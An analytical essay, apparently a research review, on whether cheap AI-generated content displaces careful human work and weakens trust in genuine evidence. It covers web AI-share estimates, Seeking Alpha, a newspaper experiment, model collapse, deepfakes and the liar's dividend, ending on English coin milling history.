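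Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model news producers who earn their money from advertising and can publish either truths or cheaper lies. A share ω of readers recognise every lie without effort, and the rest recognise none. Producing a lie costs a fraction θ of what producing a truth costs. If both groups of readers value new information equally, the condition for producers to publish only truths is ω + θ > 1. If 60 percent of readers can recognise lies and a lie costs half as much as a truth, the sum is 1.1 and nobody publishes lies. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to a tenth of that of a truth, the sum falls to 0.7. If reading time also grows with the square root of the amount of news, as in the paper's diagrams, about 97 percent of new items are then lies.

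Even then, some truthful reporting survives, because readers who can recognise it spend all their time on it, and each of the few truthful reports gets a large share of that time. In Cao's model, by contrast, nobody pays more for good work once editors stop checking. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are unsure whether AI will raise or lower the share of readers who can recognise truthful reporting, since it helps both people who write lies and people who look for them, but they presume the share will fall.

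In their model, the stock of information can also shrink when nobody lies. If people read an AI summary instead of visiting a newspaper's site, the newspaper loses advertising income and does less reporting. New reporting builds on old, so if the stock falls far enough, producing more is no longer worthwhile and the stock falls to zero. A temporary shock could start this decline. But AI also makes existing information easier to find and use, so readers may be better off at first, and the final result depends on which effect is larger.

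Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, expect producers to change what they write about instead of leaving. In their model, each producer divides limited space between information everyone values, such as whether a product is safe, and information for people with particular tastes. Fairly reliable AI summaries make producers cut their prices. Very reliable ones draw away the readers whose tastes no producer matches closely, and producers then write more for the readers they have left. Information of general interest becomes scarcer because AI has become more accurate, which is nearly the reverse of the worry that junk will crowd out good information.

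### Reputation, equal quality and cheaper filters

An editor who cannot check an article may still know who wrote it. Akerlof listed several institutions that help when buyers cannot judge quality, including guarantees, brand names, chain stores and licences. A brand name lets customers punish the maker of a bad product by not buying from it again. Likewise, a newspaper with a long record of accuracy can charge for subscriptions, and its subscribers don't have to check every article. Good and bad work then earn different rewards even though nobody inspects each item.

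The models cover little of this. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out subscriptions because, they say, the limitations of subscriptions are widely accepted. They also leave out reputation, which they say might be an important extension. They mention a field experiment in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted sources. Cao accepts in an appendix that reputation, subsidies, licensing or a love of the work may keep some careful producers going.

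Cao's main reply is that survival as a premium product, like hand-woven cloth, would not be enough, because research, unlike cloth, goes into later research and later AI models. If only a small premium market pays for careful work, fewer people will learn to do it or to judge it. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) also predicts a premium tier of human work, with AI work below it and a gap where middling human work used to be. That gap could hurt newcomers, who have no reputation yet and may need to live on middling work while they earn one. Readers can also reward a trusted source only if they know an article really came from it, which Gans warns will be harder when AI can imitate the source. Reputation is therefore a good reason to doubt that all rewards will become equal, but it protects established names better than new ones.

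Another objection is that nothing is lost when generated work replaces costlier work that is no better. Someone who needs a train timetable in French gains nothing from a translator's years of study if a free machine translation is equally accurate, and the translator can spend the time on something else. Cao accepts this for things that people simply consume. In the worked example, even a partial improvement in generated work would help. If it were worth 60 instead of 20, the reward could never fall below 60, so producers with costs of 50 could stay, provided nobody undercut them on price.

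For research and similar work, Cao answers that human learning has benefits beyond the finished item. It trains the next generation of reviewers, adds variety to the data that AI models learn from, and helps people solve new problems. These benefits can justify paying for work that the market would drop. But the complaint then changes from readers getting worse articles to buyers not paying for what authors learn by writing them. The natural remedy is to pay for that learning directly, and Cao recommends protecting apprenticeships and junior research posts. How much the learning is worth to others is an empirical question, and the answer may change as AI gets better at reviewing and teaching.

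Filtering is getting easier too. Cao agrees that better tools would raise *g* and lower *c_v*, but expects people to find ways round them and calls the outcome an open question. That seems right for detectors, since a forger can keep revising a text until it passes, but it is too cautious about checks against outside facts. GPTZero, a detection software company, found the invented citations that Cao uses as an example of what expert reviewers missed. To get past such a check, a forger would have to cite real papers, which would be some improvement, or plant false ones in the catalogue.

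The timing of such tools may matter. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), good content lasts if readers can still recognise it and effort is still rewarded. But poor content and careless reading can also take over together, so helping readers tell good content from bad is most useful before quality has fallen.

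## Evidence on whether cheap content displaces good work

In the models, careful producers leave the market if enough cheap work arrives and buyers stop paying more for better work. Estimates of the share of web text that comes from AI range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers counted different things.

### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate of how common AI text is on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of the archive's pages contained text that an AI model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

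Visokay and colleagues corrected the count of pages flagged by a detector for two kinds of error. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate the false alarms and texts of known origin to estimate the misses. Without a correction, the count can be far off when few pages are generated. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of human pages and misses 10 percent of generated ones. If a quarter of all pages are generated, it flags 24 percent, which is nearly right. If only one page in a hundred is generated, it flags almost 3 percent, about three times too many.

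*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in only 10 percent of the pages it tested. The team took 10,000 English pages from the same archive in July 2026 and ran them through one of the same detectors. Limiting the sample to English can't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. The more likely reasons are that Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for the detector's errors and that the two teams used different definitions to separate AI writing from light editing. Visokay and colleagues give a range of only 22.9 to 24.4 percent for their estimate, so the choice of method matters far more than sampling error.

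The share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that by mid-2025 roughly 35 percent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew Research Center, these make up 10 to 15 percent of pages and are not a random sample.

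*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, gives the highest estimate, that AI had written most of the text in about half of the articles published in early 2026. It averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists. The detectors did well on human articles and raw AI output, but Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had reworked.

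Graphite also found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all pages was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years to January 2025. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays level, because new pages are replacing older, mostly human-written ones, but a level share of new articles would not by itself make that rise speed up. AI text may still be becoming more common among the kinds of page that Graphite left out, such as shop listings and business sites.

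Most of the growth in AI text is on less prominent websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and found AI text on 11.6 percent of pages in the top group and 27.5 percent in the bottom one. The two lowest groups, which consist largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. One of the sites belongs to a French roofing contractor, who would be unlikely to put a journalist out of work by having a chatbot describe his services. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9 percent, mostly at small local papers.

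Cao cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI-modified text has reached 22.5 percent in computer science abstracts, up from 2.4 percent before ChatGPT. Hardly anyone had such tools then, so most of the 2.4 percent is probably error. The rest of the 22.5 percent may include a lot of text by researchers who only asked a model to tidy their English.

### What people come across

Generated pages can take readers away from human writers only if people find them. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites made up mostly of machine-written prose. It scored 15 pages from each site so that a detector's mistakes on single pages would tend to cancel out, and in tests it mislabelled only 0.12 percent of human-written sites. It found that 20.9 percent of the sites Common Crawl archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written.

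They also entered 10,000 how-to questions into the search engine Bing in 2025, and 13.6 percent of the sites in the results were mostly machine-written. Both figures are minimums, because the detector misses text from the newest models. The lower share in Bing's results suggests that Bing filters out some machine-written sites, but part of the gap may reflect growth in such sites between 2025 and 2026.

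The gap looks wider in Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, which covers the first two pages of Google results for about 31,000 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14 percent of the articles on those pages and 7 percent of those ranked first. The detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human articles in a separate test, so the true overall share may be nearer 10 percent. Of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, 18 percent were AI-generated.

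These figures are not directly comparable with the half of new articles that AI writes, because search results also include articles from before ChatGPT, and older articles have had more time to attract links. Graphite did not measure how many people visited AI-written or human-written articles. Search engines may be filtering out generated work, or they may just be favouring established pages, which would not help a careful writer who is starting now.

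More generated text has not clearly made the web less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples of new websites from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false statements, though with only 33 months to compare, they could easily have missed a small effect. Three-quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more falsehoods as AI content spread. The researchers also found that AI-written sites were much more cheerful than human-written ones and resembled one another more, so readers may be getting less variety.

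### Seeking Alpha

Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish analyses of companies, comes close to a natural experiment because AI-written articles arrived there suddenly and the company then banned them. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a study of about 76,000 of the site's articles by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou. The AI share, as estimated by detectors, rose from 1.6 percent around the launch of ChatGPT to a peak of 13.5 percent, and fell steeply after the company declared AI use equivalent to plagiarism in 2023.

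Authors who took up AI published 33.1 percent more articles than those who didn't, and this reversed after the ban. Trading in a company's shares rose by 15.6 percent in the ten minutes after a human-written article about it came out, compared with the ten minutes before, but by only 8.0 percent after an AI-written one. Readers also commented less on the AI articles, and editors featured them less often. Among authors who used AI, those with at least 18 months on the site had more effect on the market than those who joined just after ChatGPT appeared.

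The extra articles were still useful. Authors began to cover smaller companies that nobody had been writing about, and the share of companies with any coverage rose from about 40 to 47 percent. Shares became easier to trade, and prices reflected news faster. A mediocre article about a neglected company doesn't displace a good one if nobody was going to write the good one.

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares Seeking Alpha, where more than 60 editors review every submission, with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where nobody reviews posts before they appear. On Seeking Alpha, the opinions in AI-written articles helped to predict share prices a week later, and those in other articles did not. On WallStreetBets, people used AI more after a rush of buying by small investors, and larger price swings tended to follow. These are associations, and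 the two sites differ in many ways besides editing. For example, Seeking Alpha's typical reader is a wealthy and fairly experienced investor.

Bradshaw and his co-authors found AI articles less informative, which seems to conflict with the articles' power to predict prices. Both findings could be right if investors pay less attention to an AI-written article when it appears, because the price would then move less at first and have further to move afterwards. Writers also used AI more often for companies they had not covered in the previous six months, and news about such companies may take longer to spread.

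The episode has two weaknesses as a test of displacement. The ban covered all of Seeking Alpha at once, so no part of the site continued with AI for comparison. And the results the Institute reports cover what AI users produced and how the market reacted, but not whether authors who worked without AI wrote less or left.

Conditions at Seeking Alpha were also milder than in Cao's model. It pays the same fixed sum for each article, good or bad, but adds an amount that depends on how many subscribers read it. Even at the peak, fewer than one article in seven was AI-written. In the earlier worked example, careful producers began to lose money only when careful work fell below 37.5 percent of the total, and Seeking Alpha acted long before that point.

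### A German newspaper's readers

The best evidence that good sources can gain comes from an experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper. In February and March 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026) randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two picture quizzes. One group tried to pick out AI-generated images, and the other tried to name the countries shown in similar pictures. The AI quiz was meant to make people realise how hard fakes are to spot, and it evidently did. That group got 28 percent of the answers right, compared with 88 percent for the other group.

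Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The average fall in trust was tiny, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation (it was a tenth in an earlier version by Campante and colleagues). On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 from about 2.9, a loss of less than 1 percent, while trust in the tabloid *Bild* fell by 0.05 from about 0.8, a loss of about 6 percent. This fits the researchers' explanation that people may rely more on a good source, even while trusting it a little less, if they think the alternatives have become worse.

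The researchers could track the later behaviour of about 6,000 readers. Those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. The difference shrank over the following weeks, and most of it came from people who already read the paper heavily. After five months, about 97 percent of the AI-quiz group still subscribed, compared with about 96 percent of the others. That is a difference of some 35 people in a group of 3,000, but so few subscribers cancel that it reduced cancellations by almost a third. The researchers valued this at €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

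Because participants were randomly assigned, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these results. It is less clear whether the results apply to the market as a whole. Nearly all the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and those in the comparison group rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. The quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for news. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a smaller and different sample, found no lasting effect on worry or trust. One of the researchers works for the newspaper, which has an interest in the outcome.

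The same team has run a larger trial. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, registered a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One would receive an article on spotting fake videos, another an ordinary article, and the third no email. The trial ended in October 2025, but its registry entry contains no results. The results could show whether a newspaper gains by teaching readers to spot fakes as well as by alarming them, but not whether a little-known outlet would gain too.

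### Where checking fell behind

*Süddeutsche Zeitung* could rely on its name. People who judge work from strangers have to look at each item, and some of them can't keep up. Cao sorts fields into four stages by how far checking has broken down:

1. **Intact checking.** Errors are so serious that people go on checking everything, as in clinical medicine.
2. **Checking under penalty.** Checking is expensive, but punishment makes it worth doing, as in the courts.
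3. **Too much to check.** Reviewers still care about quality but receive more than they can examine, as in academic publishing and software security.
4. **No attempt to check.** Platforms reward whatever holds people's attention, however it was made.

Cao ranks different fields by stage at a single point in time and does not follow any field from one stage to the next. The ranking therefore can't show that medicine is moving toward the stage the platforms have already reached.

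One of the overwhelmed projects was cURL, a free program for transferring data. The project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025 its maintainer, Stenberg, found that AI had generated about 20 percent of the reports and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a real flaw. He considered ending or restructuring the rewards.

The reports Stenberg attributed to AI explain only part of those numbers. Out of 100 reports, he attributed 20 to AI and 5 were valid, so at least 75 were invalid reports that he did not attribute to AI. Even if every AI report was invalid, deleting them all would have raised the valid share only from 5 to about 6 percent. Either people were sending in many bad reports without using AI, or many of them had used it in ways he couldn't see.

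Another case is NHANES, a large US health survey whose data anyone can analyse. For nearly a decade, papers linking a single factor in the survey to a single illness appeared at a steady rate. Suchak and colleagues found that the rate then rose about 47-fold, around the time AI models became widely available. Maupin and colleagues found hundreds of papers that tested the same factor and illness as other papers already had, and this duplication grew seventeen-fold between 2022 and 2024.

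Such papers do harm even if every calculation is correct. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about 50 to look connected by chance, and each one can become a paper that takes up reviewers' time. But the evidence that AI caused the surge is mostly its timing, and people could use public data and a fixed recipe to produce papers in bulk without a chatbot.

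The last case is ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Esau and colleagues examined 300 submissions and found invented citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without noticing the invented citations. The finding came from GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in it, and it applies to the whole conference only if the 300 papers were typical. There is also no comparable count from before ChatGPT, when authors already made mistakes in their references. Still, authors who make honest mistakes usually garble a reference to a real paper rather than invent one, so AI is a plausible cause of many of the invented citations.

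None of these counts, as Cao reports them, shows whether good contributors left. Skilled security researchers may have stopped reporting flaws to cURL, or careful epidemiologists may have moved to other data, but Cao doesn't report anyone tracking them. The nearest evidence is about jobs. Cao cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Employers may need fewer junior workers because AI can do their tasks. That would be a loss for training, but it could happen even if nobody confused good work with bad.

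### Medicine and the courts

Doctors and lawyers also receive a great deal of AI-written text, but an error can have far more serious consequences for them than for a conference reviewer, so checking still passes Cao's threshold. Hospitals have tried AI systems that draft discharge summaries and emergency notes, and in the studies Cao cites, a clinician still reviews the drafts. This shows that hospitals have kept the review step in their procedures, but not how carefully a tired doctor reads after dozens of summaries in a day.

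According to Cao, penalties keep lawyers careful. A New York federal court imposed sanctions in 2023. Standing orders in Pennsylvania require lawyers to certify their use of AI, but such orders are evidence only of what judges want.

Courts may be coping better than peer review partly because someone benefits from catching errors, and not only because of penalties. A lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent with a strong reason to look it up, and checking a citation takes only minutes. A conference reviewer could spend an afternoon looking up references and gain nothing from finding a false one. A penalty alone would not give reviewers a reason to check.

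### AI models trained on generated text

Generated text could also affect later AI models, which learn largely from the web. In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the variety of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein asks what future models will learn from if people stop creating knowledge independently of them.

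Developers do not train on generated text alone, so the effect of mixing it with real text matters more. In *The Economics of Model Collapse*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026) simulated ten rounds of retraining on data that was 10 to 90 percent generated text, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. In the fitted formula, the logarithm of perplexity grows by 0.181 × *t* × *ρ*², where *t* is the number of rounds and *ρ* is the generated share.

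If the share of generated text were 24 percent, as on the web in August 2026, perplexity would be about 11 percent higher after ten rounds. At 50 percent it would be 57 percent higher, and at 90 percent it would more than quadruple. Because the formula squares the share, a moderate amount of generated text does little damage, and removing some of it helps a good deal. This is a single simulation with a fixed share in every run, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

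Dolezal and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the damage persists when the generated text comes from many different models, as it does on the web. They also expect it to affect mainly the first stage of training, since later stages mostly use data made for the purpose. Cao is concerned that the generated share will keep rising if careful human producers leave. Whether model collapse becomes serious therefore depends partly on whether cheap content displaces those producers.

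### Displacement, coexistence or a premium

Full displacement means that good producers leave because their work earns no more than cheap content. None of these cases shows that directly. A rising AI share of web content doesn't show it either, since the share would rise even if nobody left. The cURL, NHANES and ICLR cases come closest, but they show cheap content using up reviewers' time.

| Case | Closest description | Comparison group |
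|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Coexistence, as far as anyone has measured | None; earlier years only |
| Seeking Alpha | Coexistence, with more attention for human articles | Authors who did not use AI; no similar site without a ban |
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | A premium for a trusted source | Yes, chosen at random |
| cURL reports | Displacement of reviewers' time | None |
| NHANES papers | Possible displacement of reviewers' time | None; earlier years only |
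| ICLR 2026 citations | Failed checking, with displacement unknown | None |
| Medicine and the courts | Coexistence | None |

The only randomised experiment supports a premium, but its participants already trusted a famous newspaper. To test for displacement, researchers would need to follow careful producers who lack a famous name, count how many stop producing, and compare that with similar producers in a field that cheap content has not yet reached.

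## When genuine evidence is no longer believed

Bad coins also reduced what good ones could buy, because sellers who could not tell them apart valued both at the average. If many coins were worthless forgeries, sellers might sensibly refuse them all. Genuine recordings can lose their value in the same way. Someone may film a real crime and find that nobody accepts the film as proof.

### The liar's dividend

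The usual worry about deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings of people doing or saying things they never did) is that somebody will believe them. *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, describes a typical case, in which Russia uses increasingly lifelike AI videos to make Ukrainian troops look demoralised and the battlefield chaotic.

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, described a different kind of harm, which they called the liar's dividend: the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The liar denies something that happened, and needs no software to do so. He could also forge a recording that seems to clear him, but that would be ordinary deception, and riskier, because an expert might expose the forgery. If he only denies the event, the expert has just the genuine recording to examine.

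People who know that video can be faked are harder to deceive with a fake but easier to convince that a real video is fake. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the liar's dividend to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. If they are right, warning people about fakes also helps liars dismiss genuine evidence.

Public figures were already dismissing evidence as fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that recordings of his insulting remarks were "phony, engineered tapes".

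### How much footage can prove

People have trusted video partly because it was slow and expensive to fake, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains. Fallis adds in *Seeing is not believing* that video has often been the next best thing to being there. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. It uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms' account, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the event's probability.

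Cheap fakes make genuine footage weaker evidence, even when nobody has altered it. Suppose 1,000 officials are accused of taking bribes, 200 of them are guilty, and genuine footage exists of half of the guilty, which makes 100 films. If false footage also appears of 0.1 percent of the 800 innocent officials, that adds about one film, and an official who appears in a film has about a 99 percent probability of being guilty. If cheap fakes raise that rate to 10 percent, there are 80 false films alongside the 100 real ones, and the probability drops to about 56 percent.

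We can use the same sums to work out what a denial can add. Suppose every innocent official shown in a film calls it a fake, and so do half of the guilty ones.

| Innocent officials with footage against them | Chance of guilt, given footage | Chance of guilt, given footage and a cry of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 93 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 percent | 56 percent | 38 percent |

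The denial achieves almost nothing when fakes are rare. It helps a guilty man a lot when they are common, but only because other guilty men stay silent or confess. If all of them cried fake, listeners would learn nothing from the denial, and the chance of guilt would go back to 56 percent. So among people who reason this way, the liar's dividend shrinks as more guilty men cry fake.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022), a reply to Fallis, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues, from the study of animal signals, that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. In the middle row of the example, a tenfold rise in false footage, from 0.1 to 1 percent, lowers the chance of guilt by only six points. The size of the threat therefore depends heavily on how common fakes are, and nobody has a good figure for that.

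People have to guess how often incriminating footage appears of innocent officials, and act on that guess. Someone who puts the figure at 10 percent when it is really 0.1 percent will treat near-certain proof as little better than even odds. Harris, in *Real Fakes*, adds that fakes can damage knowledge even when they leave a true belief in place. A viewer who keeps trusting every video out of habit may be right about a genuine one and still have poor grounds for believing it.

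### Recordings that nobody plays

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries less about losing recordings that correct false testimony than about losing the care people take because they might be recorded. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a phone may have been recording, and so has a reason to tell the truth even if no recording ever appears. Rini thinks this does more good than direct correction, though recordings do that too. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording she had made on her phone. He kept denying it, and said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public didn't believe him and he soon resigned.

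She expects a series of public disputes to gradually remove this reason. In each, somebody plausibly dismisses an important recording as a deepfake, and whether or not it is one, the audience learns that recordings no longer settle arguments. Eventually people would trust a video, like a painting, only as much as they trust the person who made it. Witnesses would then have less to fear from cameras and would lie more often. The calculations above leave out this harm because they fix the number of guilty officials at 200, and that number might rise if officials no longer feared being filmed.

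Rini calls these predictions speculative. She also considers the objection that people have known about doctored photographs for decades and still trust each other's word. She replies, in part, that video with sound grips people more than still photographs do. She adds that a sceptic could once check a recording by asking for a second one of the same event, but a forger can now make that second recording with AI.

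Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never had the independent authority Rini fears they will lose. Someone who believes a news photograph depends on a profession that treats faking as misconduct and punishes it, just as someone who reads a weight off a pair of scales depends on the people who designed, tested and maintained them. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable, which is also roughly what Fallis says, but don't turn video into a different kind of evidence.

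Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of faking. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later Eugène Appert pasted the heads of Paris revolutionaries onto photographs of actors and sold the results as pictures of the revolutionaries' atrocities. Film-makers staged naval battles of the Spanish-American War with toy boats. Journalists commonly invented details to add colour, but by the late 1890s they had made "fake" a term of contempt, and press photographers later used it against colleagues who doctored pictures. Trust in news photographs grew because of these changes in professional conduct, even though faking had not become harder.

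His reply emphasized how clumsy deepfakes were in 2022 and how much skill a convincing one took, but neither is a safe assumption now. His argument about social practices doesn't need those claims, but it has a gap. Editors can punish a staff photographer, but a passer-by who films a beating and posts it anonymously belongs to no profession, and Rini's argument is largely about people like that.

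A case from Gabon tests both accounts. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo appeared in a video, his first public appearance since a stroke some months earlier. Some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and some believed he was dead. The accusation contributed to a failed coup. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared.

Events went much as Rini would predict, because a recording that should have settled a simple question of fact made the dispute worse. Habgood-Coote's account better explains who doubted it. The doubters were Bongo's opponents, who suspected the army of using his image to stay in power, so they would probably have distrusted a written bulletin about his health too. The episode would support Rini's larger claim only if it made people in Gabon doubt recordings from sources they used to trust, and neither philosopher offers evidence that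 it did. It also isn't a clear case of the liar's dividend, because the doubters may have been sincerely mistaken and weren't trying to escape blame for anything.

### Politicians who cry fake

Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a true report fake. They ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the report as fake. One version of the statement was about how hard it is to know what is true, and the other was meant to rally supporters against the politician's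 opponents.

After written reports, both versions raised support for the politician compared with silence, the first by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. Even people from the opposing party became slightly more supportive.

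Video was much harder to deny. Only one of the four comparisons that used video found a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version that attacked opponents. That experiment took place in November 2022, just after an election, which may have made people more partisan. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 percent in the first experiment to 8 percent. The researchers could not tell which of these changes mattered, or whether the two samples just differed.

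Fallis's account predicts this contrast between text and video. Anyone can make up a written report, so an innocent person can believably say "that story is false." But the experiments ended before good video generators were cheap and widely available. If viewers now think video is as easy to fake as text, denying a video may work as well as denying a written report.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on talk of fakery. In a separate experiment on 2,996 people, claiming fakery won the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to issue plain denials, so much of the "dividend" may be older than deepfakes. People also did not have to believe the denial to reward it. In earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question about belief, support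 rose with no clear change in belief. But when the last experiment asked whether the politician had really made the remark, the share who thought so fell from 44 percent to about 35.

General trust in the media was no lower when politicians called a story fake than when they stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower when they called the story fake than when they apologized, perhaps because an apology confirms that the press was right. Each participant saw only one or two such statements, so the results can't show how years of them would affect trust.

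### General distrust and better-aimed distrust

A drop in belief is fine if people mostly stop believing fakes. Suppose that people believe 80 of 100 genuine videos and 50 of 100 fakes before seeing a warning. If one warning lowers those numbers to 78 and 20, it has helped people tell genuine videos from fakes. If another lowers them to 50 and 20, people are more suspicious of both kinds but no better at telling them apart, because the gap is still 30 points. In a study that showed people only fakes, the two warnings would appear equally effective.

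Even the second result could be reasonable if fakes had become much more common and nobody could recognise them, as in the bribery example. The evidence of harmful general distrust would be clearer if people doubted genuine recordings far more than the actual number of fakes justified, and kept doubting them after a second camera or a newsroom they trusted had confirmed the event.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested genuine and fake material separately, and reports that short lessons made people better at recognising AI-generated images and no worse at recognising real ones. This is evidence against the idea that educating the public must help liars. However, the study covered still images, and no politician was urging participants to disbelieve a particular one. The content of the warning probably matters too. The *Süddeutsche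 Zeitung* quiz mainly taught readers that they could not spot fakes, and they came away trusting every news source slightly less.

People may also distrust the wrong videos. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found in three studies that distorted pictures or sound, and the visible flaws left by deepfake software, can make a video less credible. This helps people reject crude fakes, but it could also lead them to doubt real footage that a witness filmed on a cheap phone, while a forger with good software could avoid these flaws.

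### Courtrooms and wars

A liar in court may benefit without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, uses "synthetic doubt" to mean a challenge to digital evidence based on the possibility that AI made or altered it. Its examples are hypothetical. In one, a commander faced with a video of himself giving an unlawful order says that somebody cloned his voice. The judges may eventually reject this claim, but it can still help the defence procedurally, for instance if the prosecution needs months and scarce experts to answer it. A test of belief like the one Schiff and colleagues used would not measure that burden.

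Political views seem to have shaped how people judged a recording from Sudan's civil war more than any general suspicion of recordings did. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the response to an audio clip, shared by an Israeli news presenter in March 2024, in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated the clip, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned the use of AI. People distrusted the post mainly because it clashed with their political views, and some believed the recording but rejected the presenter's account of it. They were often right to be suspicious, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording just as readily.

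Ukraine's public broadcaster has also had to deal with AI disinformation in wartime, as 小寺 (Kodera, 2026) discusses in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese report on a conference about media provenance held in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. Kodera writes that viewers now struggle to find visible flaws in generated video, so broadcasters who had expected signed records of a file's origin to help expose fakes now need them mainly to authenticate genuine footage. Exposing fakes does not show a doubtful viewer that a newsroom's own pictures are real.

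## How England stopped clipping and replaced its silver, 1662 to 1816

From 1662 the Mint made coins on which any cut would show, so that a shopkeeper could see whether a shilling was whole. Hanging clippers had not given him a way to check, just as exposing one fake picture does not prove another genuine.

### A mark on the edge

In 1649 the government invited Peter Blondeau, an engineer at the Paris Mint, to make coins in London by machine. Rollers pressed the silver to an even thickness, a cutter punched out round blanks, and a screw press stamped them with steady pressure instead of a hammer blow. People called these milled coins. The Mint's moneyers opposed the idea. In a trial they produced a dozen poor coins while Blondeau produced 300 good ones, but the government would not provide the £1,400 he needed for buildings and equipment. He got regular work at the Mint only after Charles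 II called him back in 1661.

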